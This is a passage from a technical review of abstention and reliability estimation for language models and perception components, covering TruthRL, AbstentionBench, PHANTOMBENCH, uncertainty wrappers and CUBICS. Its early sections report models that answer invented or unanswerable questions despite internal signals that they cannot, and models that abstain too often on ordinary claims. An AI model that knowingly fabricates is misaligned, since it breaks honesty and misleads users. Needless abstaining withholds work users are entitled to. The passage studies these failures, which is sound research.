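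In 2024, R-Tuning applied the idea to language models through supervised examples. The designer first has the model answer the training questions and checks its answers against the reference answers. Each training example then consists of the question, the reference answer and a statement of certainty, either "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In use, the system treats an answer marked as unsure as an abstention. The labels describe the model as it was before this training, so they can become outdated as the model learns.

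Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the answers the model gives during training. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula above, L = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one of five responses is correct, one abstains and three are wrong, the average reward is −0.4, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If three are correct, one abstains and one is wrong, the average is +0.4 and the abstention becomes less likely. A binary reward scores abstentions and errors the same, so it never favours an abstention over a wrong guess. In the experiments of *TruthRL*, the binary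 reward quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing, while the three-valued reward preserved it. This is more direct evidence for the view, since only the reward differed.

### How well language models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention. Some questions have no known answer, some leave out necessary information, and others rest on a false premise or outdated facts. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training targets. This fits the incentive argument if that training rewards only correct final answers, though other parts of the training could also have caused the decline.

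Jung and Gonen (2026) built a newer test, *PHANTOMBENCH*, from more than 62,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They made these by recombining parts of real ones and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens, so a model that supplies information about one is making it up. They tested six open models on the full set and 15 others on parts of it. Among the six, the share of responses that did not abstain ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

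The wording of the question mattered a great deal. The six models wrongly accepted invented terms as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether a term exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The difference was much larger for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, which at its low reasoning setting failed to abstain on 4% of questions about existence and 55% of questions about meaning. With a medium reasoning budget, its failure rate on questions about meaning fell to 41%, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain why reasoning models did badly. Larger models weren't reliably better either. On questions about meaning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed 26% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter one failed 51% of the time.

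The commercial models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, are from 2025, so the figures don't describe the newest systems. Jung and Gonen also note that web search often helps commercial products abstain, because a search for an invented name finds nothing.

A model can also abstain too often. The models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims, each with fact-checkers' evidence mixed with irrelevant passages. A model with 9 billion parameters reached the right verdict on 186 claims, while one with 27 billion from the same family did so on only 156. The larger models in the study abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they gave a verdict. When several model roles proposed and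 audited findings, the system abstained on almost half the claims and reached the right verdict on 153 to 164. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims.

An abstention may still contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found false or invented information about related concepts in 17% of them. A system that records only whether the model abstained would miss these errors.

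### Signals inside the model

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have no internal signal that the question is unanswerable, or it may have one that does not affect its output. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often fail to abstain even though their internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and abstaining. Before a model wrote its first token, they took the highest logit of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit of any token that could begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference, or margin, predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases.

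The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model on all three datasets, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.91. But on average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which the model was about to answer.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads and feed-forward layers. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of these parts an adjustable gate that scales its output. They tuned the gates to separate the two kinds of question, then applied pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them in another. A part promotes answering if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstaining if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. In the median model, about 5% of the parts belonged to either group. The parts that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network, and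 the later parts that promote abstaining often fail to cancel their combined contribution.

Strengthening the abstaining parts reduced wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but increased wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small additional network that took the separate contributions as its input reduced wrongful abstentions to 12.7% and improved the accuracy of the decision by 12.2 percentage points, to 81.4%. Some of that gain may come from choosing the cutoff on held-out data instead of fixing it at zero, but the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, also rose from 0.78 to 0.86. On two datasets the network had not seen in training, the accuracy gain was 6.9 points.

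These measurements support the claim that models make poor use of information they contain. They do not show that abstention training would fix this, because the improvement came from a separate classifier, with the model's weights unchanged. They also cover only unanswerable questions, and wrong answers to ordinary factual questions may have other causes.

### A comparison at equal coverage

It is hard to tell from published scores whether training a model to abstain works better than using a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model gives more false answers but also far more correct ones.

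Zhang and colleagues compare systems at matched coverage. They measure the share of questions a trained model answers, set the external threshold so that the other system answers the same share, and compare the error rates among the answers. Any difference may arise because the trained model has learned to give better answers or because it is better at choosing which questions to decline.

To separate the two, they start from the errors of the original model. Correcting a wrong answer removes an error, spoiling a correct answer adds one, and declining a question that the original model got wrong removes one. Dividing by the number of answered questions gives

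r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D,

where r is the selective risk, r₀ the original model's error rate on all questions and c the coverage. A, the answering ability, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of answered questions. D, the distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the original model had answered wrongly. At the same coverage and with the same original model, two systems can differ only in A and D.

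After TruthRL training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of TriviaQA questions with a selective risk of 16.2%. The original model had a risk of 22.1% when a threshold on semantic entropy was set to give the same coverage. D was 86.2% for TruthRL and 86.8% for the threshold, so selection was slightly better with the threshold. A was 6.1% for TruthRL and zero for the threshold, since a threshold doesn't change any answers. TruthRL's advantage therefore came entirely from A.

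The result was similar across nine settings, which paired three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with three sets of factual questions. D averaged 84.29% for TruthRL and 84.64% for semantic entropy, but was only 59% for the mean log-probability of the answer and 75% for the model's rating of its own answer. By the formula, declining questions at random would give about 55%, the average error rate of the original models. Trained abstention therefore looks much better at choosing which questions to decline when it is compared with a weak confidence score. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in every setting and averaged 5.1%.

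The split is arithmetically exact, but its assessment of TruthRL's abstentions is based on the original model's answers. If training taught the model an answer and it still abstained, the abstention counts as correct. D is therefore not a pure measure of how well the trained model recognizes its own errors.

If better answers explain the advantage, ordinary training for accuracy should provide it too. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then applied an external threshold. This kind of reward teaches a model to guess, but the guesses do less harm here because the threshold can withhold them before anyone relies on them. The table shows the average selective risk over the nine settings, in percent, at the coverage of each trained method. UCPO is a variant of abstention training that adjusts its rewards during training.

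| System | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The abstention-trained model | 29.0 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 23.6 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Original model, probe | 24.8 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | 22.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Accuracy-trained model, probe | 20.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model, but TruthRL did much better. Zhang and colleagues trained it with three rewards for abstaining, which gives 27 comparisons over the nine settings. Accuracy training with a probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of them, and its mean risk was 1.5 points lower. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, the mean risk was only 0.17 points lower.

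The advantage also depended on the model. The system with the probe won all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, by 5 points on average. On the other two models it won eight of 18, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The study therefore shows that an external threshold can match the best abstention training tested, but it is weak evidence that thresholds are better in general. It doesn't cover large models, long answers or unanswerable questions. Its automatic grader agreed with human graders on 91% of 300 responses, and in nearly all the other cases it marked a correct answer as wrong or as an abstention.

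Zhang and colleagues relate their result to a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues that a classifier's gains from learning to reject could come from better classification rather than better rejection.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports a smaller comparison using Qwen3-14B. One method kept the answering model fixed and trained a separate copy to judge whether a proposed answer is correct. On TriviaQA, this selector had 30.9% coverage and a 14.5% error rate, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for a calibrated threshold on the original model's own rating. Reinforcement learning on the answering model gave no consistent gain, but each run used only 504 questions, so a longer run might do better. On a second set of questions, the selector scored below a system that always abstains.

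### One answer rate per model

A designer can move an external threshold at any time, but a model trained to abstain usually has a single coverage. In principle, the designer could choose that coverage through the reward. If the reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and r for abstaining, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining should therefore produce models that answer when their confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively.

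The models that Zhang and colleagues trained with these rewards hardly differed in coverage, which varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings. For Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure entities, coverage rose from 19.5% at the lowest reward for abstaining to 23.2% at the highest, although a higher reward should lower it.

Trying a wider range of rewards for abstaining did not help. With a reward of −1, abstaining is as bad as an error, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, an ideal model would decline only questions on which its chance of being right is below 5%, but coverage fell sharply. Further increases in the reward changed coverage little and sometimes raised it instead of lowering it.

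Che and colleagues (2026), whose analysis Zhang and colleagues cite, attribute this narrowing to a loss of the training signal. The way GRPO compares rewards can explain part of this loss. If all the sampled responses to a question are abstentions, they receive the same reward, so none is above the average and the reward does not push the model towards answering again.

Stating the penalty in the prompt might restore some control over how often a model answers. The four frontier models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, which suggests that one model can have several answer rates. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tried to train this ability by varying the threshold in the prompts and rewards, again without a consistent gain.

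### What training may still add

The best experimental evidence against Zhang and colleagues' position is in their own appendix. They added a probe to a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B so that the system could also withhold some of the answers the model gave. On two of the three question sets, this combination was competitive with accuracy training plus a probe at low coverage, and sometimes better. On the third, the two systems were about equal. Abstention training may therefore still be useful where errors are so serious that the system should answer few questions. Coverage can't exceed the trained model's own rate, because the model produces no answer when it abstains.

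Accuracy training often weakened the confidence signals of Llama-3.1-8B, including semantic entropy, which partly supports the incentive argument. A probe refitted after training largely kept its ranking quality, but not every user can fit one, and semantic entropy took ten additional responses per question in this study. A model that has learned to abstain can do so in a single response, without any other component.

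Abstention training can have side effects. Yang and colleagues found that it risks weakening a model's problem-solving ability in mathematics. On factual questions, TruthRL showed no such loss, and its net effect on the answers was positive in every setting.

Another argument for training is that an external threshold can only withhold an answer. If a question rests on a false premise or leaves out something essential, the most useful response is to point this out or ask for the missing information, and the model has to produce that response itself. Zhang and colleagues did not test such questions. Kirichenko and colleagues did, and found the models poor at abstaining on them, but they did not compare training with an external threshold.

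## Estimating reliability from outside the model, situation by situation

Confidence thresholds and abstention training rely on information from the model itself. A separate estimator can instead compare current conditions with a record of the conditions in which the model was previously right or wrong.

The main argument for estimating reliability outside the model is that recognizing a traffic sign and judging how far to rely on the result require different information. A rain sensor doesn't help to tell a stop sign from a speed limit, so designers have little reason to feed its readings to the network that classifies signs. But those readings help predict how often the network will be wrong, as do the vehicle's position, the time of day and a fault report from the camera. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, describes this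 mismatch as a major drawback of building uncertainty estimates into the model.

An outside estimator also works on a closed model. It needs the model's outputs, a description of the conditions and, for fitting, the correct answers, but no weights or internal scores. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project in which this German research institute and the engineering company IAV added the institute's estimator to an existing component. People can also inspect such an estimator. If it consists of conditions such as "rain above 5 mm per hour", a camera specialist can check whether they make sense and whether an important one is missing.

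As in the fog example, such an estimator gives easy and hard images the same reliability estimate if they share the same conditions. Adding the model's confidence score to the conditions could help, if the score is available.

Robotics researchers had worked on such estimators earlier. In 2016, Daftry and colleagues used the term "introspection" for a robot's ability to assess its own perception, and trained a model to predict from camera images when the vision system of a small autonomous aircraft would fail. Gurău and colleagues (2018) predicted how well a car's perception would work at a given place from its performance there on earlier drives. An image-based predictor can make a separate estimate for each image, but it may be as opaque as the model it assesses and may fail on the same unfamiliar images. A record of places is easy to inspect but doesn't cover roads the car has never driven.

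### How an uncertainty wrapper works

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed a general method for building an outside estimator. An uncertainty wrapper is software around an unchanged model that gives each output an upper limit on the probability that the output is wrong. In this line of work, "uncertainty" means the probability of error.

The method distinguishes three sources of error. A traffic-sign classifier may confuse two similar signs even in perfect images (model fit), misread a sign because of rain on the lens (input quality), or meet a foreign sign it was never meant to handle (scope compliance). Testing the model measures the error from model fit, and the wrapper estimates the other two for each case as it arises.

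The designer first defines the target application scope, for example passenger cars driving in Germany, and chooses facts that show whether a case lies inside it, such as the car's GPS position. The scope check can compare these facts with fixed boundaries or measure how similar the case is to the development data. It outputs a probability that the case is out of scope.

For cases inside the scope, the designer lists quality factors that could affect the model's accuracy, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens. Each factor needs a measurement, which may come from a sensor or from another network, such as one trained to detect rain in images.

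The designer then runs the model on labelled training cases, records whether each output is right, and fits a decision tree that predicts correctness from the quality factors. At each step, the tree splits the cases on the factor and value that best separate correct outputs from errors. Each final group, called a leaf, is a situation, but the data determine its boundaries.

Each leaf's error rate on the training cases is biased, because the fitting procedure chose the divisions to suit those cases. The designer therefore runs new cases through the finished tree and recounts the errors in each leaf. These calibration cases must have the mix of conditions expected in use, but the training cases need not. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, for example, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) varied the weather evenly in training so that the tree had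 enough examples of every kind.

A leaf with few calibration cases may have a low error rate by luck, so the wrapper reports an upper confidence limit instead of the observed rate. A standard way to compute this limit for k errors among n cases at a confidence level of CL is to find the error rate q for which

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − CL.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is q. With 10 errors among 1,000 cases, the observed rate is 1%, but the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 2.4%. This confidence level means that, if the calibration cases are independent, the limit for a given leaf will be too low in about one calibration in a thousand.

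The last step combines the tree's estimate with the scope check. Since no representative sample of everything outside the scope exists, *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* makes the worst-case assumption that outputs there are never correct. The probability of a correct output is then the probability of being in scope times the probability of being correct given that, so

error probability = 1 − (1 − p_out)(1 − q),

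where p_out is the probability of being out of scope and q is the limit for the leaf. If p_out is 5% and q is 1.7%, the combined estimate is 6.6%.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate the result with a sign classifier intended for Germany. The wrapper gives an upper limit on the classifier's error probability at a confidence level of 99.99%. At a position in Germany, the limit is below 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% with 7 mm of rain per hour. At a position in New York it is 100%, so the wrapper offers no assurance, however clear the image is.

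### Tests on traffic signs and blood cells

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested wrappers on a German collection of 1,307 image series, each taken as a car approached a sign. They added nine artificial defects, including rain, haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. Each leaf of the wrappers' trees held at least 200 calibration cases, and the confidence level was 99.9%.

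A car sees the same sign many times, so Groß and colleagues also combined the successive outputs by voting. Over series of ten images, voting reduced the error rate from 7.89% for single images to 5.57%. To estimate how reliable the voted answer was, they fitted another tree that used the quality factors together with facts about the series, such as how many earlier outputs agreed with the voted answer. Multiplying the error probabilities of the individual images would give 0.1% for three images at 10% each, but that calculation assumes independent errors, and a dirty lens affects all three images.

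The table compares the methods. Overconfidence is the part of the Brier score due to underestimating the observed error rate. Lower is better in both columns.

| Output | Error probability | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | Wrapper for that image | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Wrapper for the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product over all images | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
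| Vote | Lowest over all images | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | Highest over all images | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Wrapper with facts about the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

The product has a better Brier score than the latest image's estimate but about 140 times the overconfidence, so a reader who looked only at the Brier score would miss the problem. The series-based wrapper gave 65.9% of cases the lowest available error probability, 0.72%. Two of the four series facts were enough for the best score: the share of earlier outputs that agreed with the vote and the sum of their estimated reliabilities.

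The 99.9% confidence level is still doubtful because the confidence limit treats every outcome as independent. The 109,760 calibration outcomes come from only 392 original series, which Groß and colleagues copied 28 times with different defects and cut to ten images each. The wrapper showed no overconfidence on the test series, but these came from the same collection and had the same kinds of artificial defect.

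Dependence between cases had a visible effect in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), which applied wrappers to flow cytometry. This technique passes blood cells through a laser beam one by one and measures the light from each. Small neural networks identified four types of cell in samples from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measurements per sample. The study used the samples of 33 donors to fit the trees, 33 for calibration and 34 for testing.

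The researchers derived quality factors from the measurements, including the intensity of the light, how many other cells in the sample gave similar readings, and whether the network assigned similar cells to the same type. For natural killer cells, the hardest type to classify, the best combination of factors reduced the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. The network's output was also a useful factor, because the network's accuracy differed between cells it assigned to a type and cells it did not. The more elaborate factors brought no improvement for B cells and T cells, which the networks already classified almost perfectly.

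Doctors use the share of each cell type in a sample, so the study also turned the error probabilities into a range for that share. Counted in cells, the lower end is the number assigned to the type minus the expected number of false members, and the upper end is the number assigned plus the expected number of missed members. Suppose a network assigns 200 of 1,000 cells to a type with an error probability of 2% each, and rejects the other 800 with an error probability of 1% each. The range is then 196 to 208 cells, or 19.6% to 20.8% of the sample.

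Most of the ranges contained the true share, and they tended to be wider for samples with larger errors. For one donor, sample 18, the network made many errors and the range was too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that this may be because cells from the same sample are dependent. A leaf's error rate is an average over donors, so if one person's cells are unusual, far more of the outputs in that leaf can be wrong at once. More cells from the same 33 calibration donors would not reveal this variation, and Jöckel and colleagues say that collecting blood from enough donors to measure it well is unrealistic.

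Both studies left out the scope check because all their cases were in scope, so neither tested the complete wrapper or its combined formula. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes a separate attempt to build a scope estimate, using traffic-sign images with artificial corruptions such as blur and fog.

### Jumps at the boundaries of a tree

A decision tree changes its estimate abruptly at each boundary. If it separates pedestrians nearer than 15 metres from those farther away, the estimated error probability may jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the detector's accuracy hardly changes. Noise in the distance measurement can then make the estimate switch back and forth.

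Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother replacements for the tree. A random forest averages the estimates of many trees. Fuzzy trees and soft trees send a case down several branches with different weights, so a pedestrian near the boundary gets a mixture of the estimates from both sides. The other two average many fuzzy trees or many soft trees. To test the replacements, the researchers ran YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on simulated street scenes, with about 400,000 data points for calibration and about 400,000 for evaluation.

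The ordinary tree had a Brier score of 0.122. Only the random forest did better, with 0.119, while the fuzzy methods had about 0.137 and the soft ones about 0.163. Gerber and colleagues still rate the forest as less attractive in many cases because its estimates appeared badly calibrated. They divide the Brier score into unreliability, which comes from miscalibration, and unspecificity, which comes from differences between cases that the estimates miss. Unreliability was 0.0007 for the tree and 0.113 for the forest.

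This difference may come from how unreliability is measured. The unreliability part of the Brier score compares each estimate with the error rate among the cases that received it. A tree produces few distinct estimates, so many cases share each one. A smooth method can give almost every case its own estimate, and the error rate for a single case is either 0 or 1. Nearly the whole Brier score then counts as unreliability, even if the estimates are well calibrated. The soft tree fits this pattern, with 0.16238 of its total score of 0.16239 attributed to unreliability. Grouping similar estimates would show whether the smoother methods are overconfident. The total Brier score doesn't depend on the grouping, so the fuzzy and soft trees still did poorly by that measure.

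The experiment also relied on the simulator for the distance and degree of occlusion of every pedestrian, including those the detector missed. A real car would need another sensor to measure the distance to a person its camera had failed to detect.

### Wrappers compared with other estimators

Gerber and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark by Jöckel and Kläs that compared wrappers with deep ensembles, the averaged networks described under thresholding. In that comparison, wrappers were especially useful under non-ideal conditions such as limited training data.

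Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, compared uncertainty wrappers with conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Wrappers gave more reliable error probabilities for single answers, which conformal prediction is not designed to provide. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods was best at adapting to each case and keeping its guarantee under particular conditions. The institute that developed the wrapper also carried out all these studies, so independent tests would add much to the evidence.

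### From situations to an operational profile

If the reliability in each situation is known, the average for any planned use follows from how often each situation occurs:

average reliability = Σ_i P(situation i) × reliability in situation i.

The list of probabilities P(situation i) is called an operational profile. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) traces the idea to John Musa's work on conventional software, which tied reliability to a numerical description of expected use. Later Bayesian methods divided the space of inputs or conditions into cells and allowed for uncertainty about the profile itself.

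As with the foggy images earlier, an engineer can reuse the estimates when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a detector finds 65% of people on clear days, 58% on rainy nights and 25% in fog at dawn or dusk. If 90%, 8% and 2% of people are in these situations, respectively, it finds 63.6% of them overall. In a region where the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, it finds 57.3%. The engineer has to weight each situation by the number of people in it, because a foggy road with no people on it doesn't affect the percentage found.

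### CUBICS

CUBICS keeps such a record up to date while a component is in use. The record is meant to support a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. For example, a car maker could run a new detector in shadow mode, where its outputs have no effect on the car, and record its successes and failures. The method requires a way to establish afterwards whether each output was right.

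Engineers first divide the intended operating conditions into situations. For example, two values each for rain, wind and time of day give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. Each further condition multiplies this number, which leaves many situations with little data. Within each situation, CUBICS treats the component's outputs as independent trials with a constant probability of failure.

The record for each situation takes the form of an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus that represents missing evidence separately from evidence for or against a claim. After r successes and f failures, the opinion consists of

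belief b = r / (r + f + W),

disbelief d = f / (r + f + W),

uncertainty u = W / (r + f + W),

which add up to 1. The prior weight W determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and Herd and colleagues set it to 2. The expected probability of success is

E = b + a · u,

where the base rate a is the probability assumed before any evidence, usually 0.5. With these values, E is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. In statistical terms, the opinion is a way of writing a Beta distribution. The quantity u depends only on the amount of evidence, so it is not the error probability that wrappers call uncertainty.

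CUBICS also uses an opinion about the current value of each condition, such as whether it is raining, and multiplies these to obtain a probability for each situation. This assumes that the conditions are independent. Fog, for example, is common around dawn, so multiplying the separate frequencies of fog and dawn can understate how often they occur together. An operation called deduction then combines the situations into one overall opinion, whose expected value is the weighted average given above.

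The current situation may be uncertain, so CUBICS divides each new observation among the possible situations according to their current probabilities, where w_i is the probability of situation i. A success increases r_i by w_i, and a failure increases f_i by w_i. If clear weather has probability 0.8 and fog has probability 0.2, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather and 0.2 to the failure count for fog.

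This rule can hide real differences between situations, because the records differ only to the extent that the system can tell the situations apart. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 on every image, both records would contain the same ratio of successes to failures, and their estimates would converge to the same value even if the detector worked perfectly in clear weather and always failed in fog.

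Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS on 5,000 simulated cycles with eight situations, and it recovered the failure rates they had built in. Because the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions and always provided the true situation, the test checks that the calculation works but not how well the method performs in real conditions.

### Fog at dawn or dusk

The second test used YOLOv12, a newer version of the detector family in the boundary study, on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a collection of American driving scenes. Each labelled person counted as a success if the detector found them and a failure if not, so the test estimated recall, the share of people present that the detector finds.

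| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

In the last row, 5 successes, 17 failures and W = 2 give a denominator of 24. Belief is 5/24 = 0.208, disbelief is 17/24 = 0.708, and uncertainty is 2/24 = 0.083. The expected recall is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25. Under the corresponding Beta distribution, the true recall is between about 0.10 and 0.44 with 95% probability.

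An engineer could not see this result from the pooled recall of 0.653, which is computed over 24,650 people. Only 22 of them, less than 0.1%, were in fog at dawn or dusk, so even a recall of zero for that group would hardly change the average.

Herd and colleagues cite this situation as one where recall appears adequate but uncertainty remains high, and where more testing is needed before deployment. But 0.25 doesn't look adequate next to 0.65. If the detector found 65% of people in such fog and the outcomes were independent, it would find 5 or fewer out of 22 only about six times in 100,000.

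The outcomes are probably not independent, however. People in the same image share the same fog, light and camera, and a group at the far side of a crossing may disappear together. Survey statisticians allow for this by replacing the number of observations n with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of observations per group and ρ the correlation within a group. If the 22 people had appeared in two images of 11 each, with a correlation of 0.3, they would carry as much information as 5.5 independent observations. Expected recall would be 0.30 and the uncertainty 0.27, more than three times the published value. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster, for example among people in dark clothing at night, but their formula for u counts every person in full.

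The base rate matters most where evidence is scarce. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw recall would be zero, but CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. This avoids a firm conclusion from one case, but it also gives a situation with no data an expected recall of 0.5, twice that of people in fog at dawn or dusk. A user who ranks situations by expected value alone would therefore prefer the untested one. An uncertainty wrapper avoids this because its upper limit on error rises towards 100% as the amount of evidence falls.

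### Evidence in the wrong situation

A mislabelled image adds its outcomes to the wrong record. Herd and colleagues simulated this by moving between 0% and 50% of the outcomes for clear days into the record for fog at dawn or dusk. They report that the estimate became more optimistic, but u increased as they misplaced more evidence. They conclude that such errors mainly weaken the distinction between situations and do not lead to overconfident, falsely precise assessments.

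Their formulas imply the opposite. Since u is W divided by the sum of W and the number of observations, it falls with every outcome added to a record, even one that doesn't belong there. The table shows the calculation, assuming the moved outcomes have the average recall for clear days.

| Share of clear-day outcomes moved | Outcomes in the fog record | Expected recall | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
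| 0% | 22 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 0.31 | 0.071 |
| 1% | 64 | 0.51 | 0.030 |
| 5% | 234 | 0.61 | 0.008 |

One percent of the 4,242 clear-day outcomes is about 42, nearly twice the 22 that belong in the fog record. Adding them doubles the estimated recall and cuts the uncertainty by almost two thirds. The 95% range moves to roughly 0.39 to 0.62, which excludes the detector's actual recall in fog of 5 in 22 (about 0.23), so the estimate is overconfident in the ordinary sense. Herd and colleagues are right that u stays above its value for clear days, but it should be compared with the uncertainty that the 22 genuine outcomes justify.

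They also report that realistic levels of misassignment do not change how the situations rank by risk. By the same calculation, fog at dawn or dusk appears safer than a rainy night once about 2.7% of the clear-day outcomes are in the wrong record.

Fractional updating doesn't prevent this. If the system correctly reports a 1% chance of fog at dawn or dusk on every clear-day image, the rule still adds 1% of each outcome to the fog record, which adds up to the same 42 outcomes. A rare situation is vulnerable whenever a much more common one resembles it, because a small share of the common cases can outnumber all the rare ones. Ignoring weights below a cutoff would help in this example, but it would also discard evidence from images whose situation is uncertain.

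CUBICS also combines all the situations into an overall opinion. For people, this opinion has the same expected recall as the pooled record, 0.653, but about 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues take this as a sign that the pooled estimate may be overconfident. It is overconfident when applied to a single situation or a different mix of conditions, but not when applied to the average over the same mix with independent outcomes, because 24,650 outcomes determine that average very precisely. The overall opinion's uncertainty of 0.00174 is what a single record of about 1,150 outcomes would have. Some extra caution may be sensible because outcomes for people in the same image are dependent, but the study doesn't test whether this is the right amount.

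### A record for each situation and an estimate for each input

CUBICS and uncertainty wrappers both count errors in groups of similar cases. CUBICS gives engineers a record for each situation, which can show where a component is weak and where more tests are needed. A wrapper instead provides an estimate with each output, which the rest of the system can use immediately.

During operation, a system could also look up its current situation in the CUBICS record. If the system assigns a probability of 0.8 to a clear day and 0.2 to fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.57. But the lookup would return the same value for a person 5 metres away and one 50 metres away. A wrapper can use distance as a factor to separate the two, although cases within a leaf still share one estimate.

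The record for people also measures something other than the reliability of an output. Recall is the probability that the detector finds a person who is there. When the detector reports nobody, the planner needs the probability that nobody is there, which also depends on how common people are. Suppose 1% of the places the detector checks in fog contain a person, recall is 0.25, and there are no false alarms. The probability that a place without a detection is empty is

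0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.75) = 0.992.

That figure was already 0.99 before the detector ran, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Recall is more informative for a safety case because it shows that the detector misses three out of four people. Estimating the reliability of a single output would also require a record of the number of false alarms and the frequency of people in each situation.

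## Using an output as provisional evidence

A system can treat each output of a component as provisional evidence and weigh it with other information before acting. Even a doubtful output is informative if the system has an estimate of how reliable the component is in the current situation. For example, a detector's report of a pedestrian in fog may be too uncertain to justify emergency braking but still be a good reason to slow down. A system that can only accept or abstain cannot use the report this way, because it either treats an output as true or discards it.

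### Act, check or hand over

Chow's rule compares answering with abstaining. Many systems have an option in between, such as taking another image or consulting a second sensor. Let an error cost 1, and let p again be the probability that the output is correct. Handing the case over costs h, which includes the expected cost of the recipient's mistakes. A check costs c and corrects a share s of the errors. The expected costs are:

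- acting on the output: 1 − p
- checking it first: c + (1 − s)(1 − p)
- handing the case over: h

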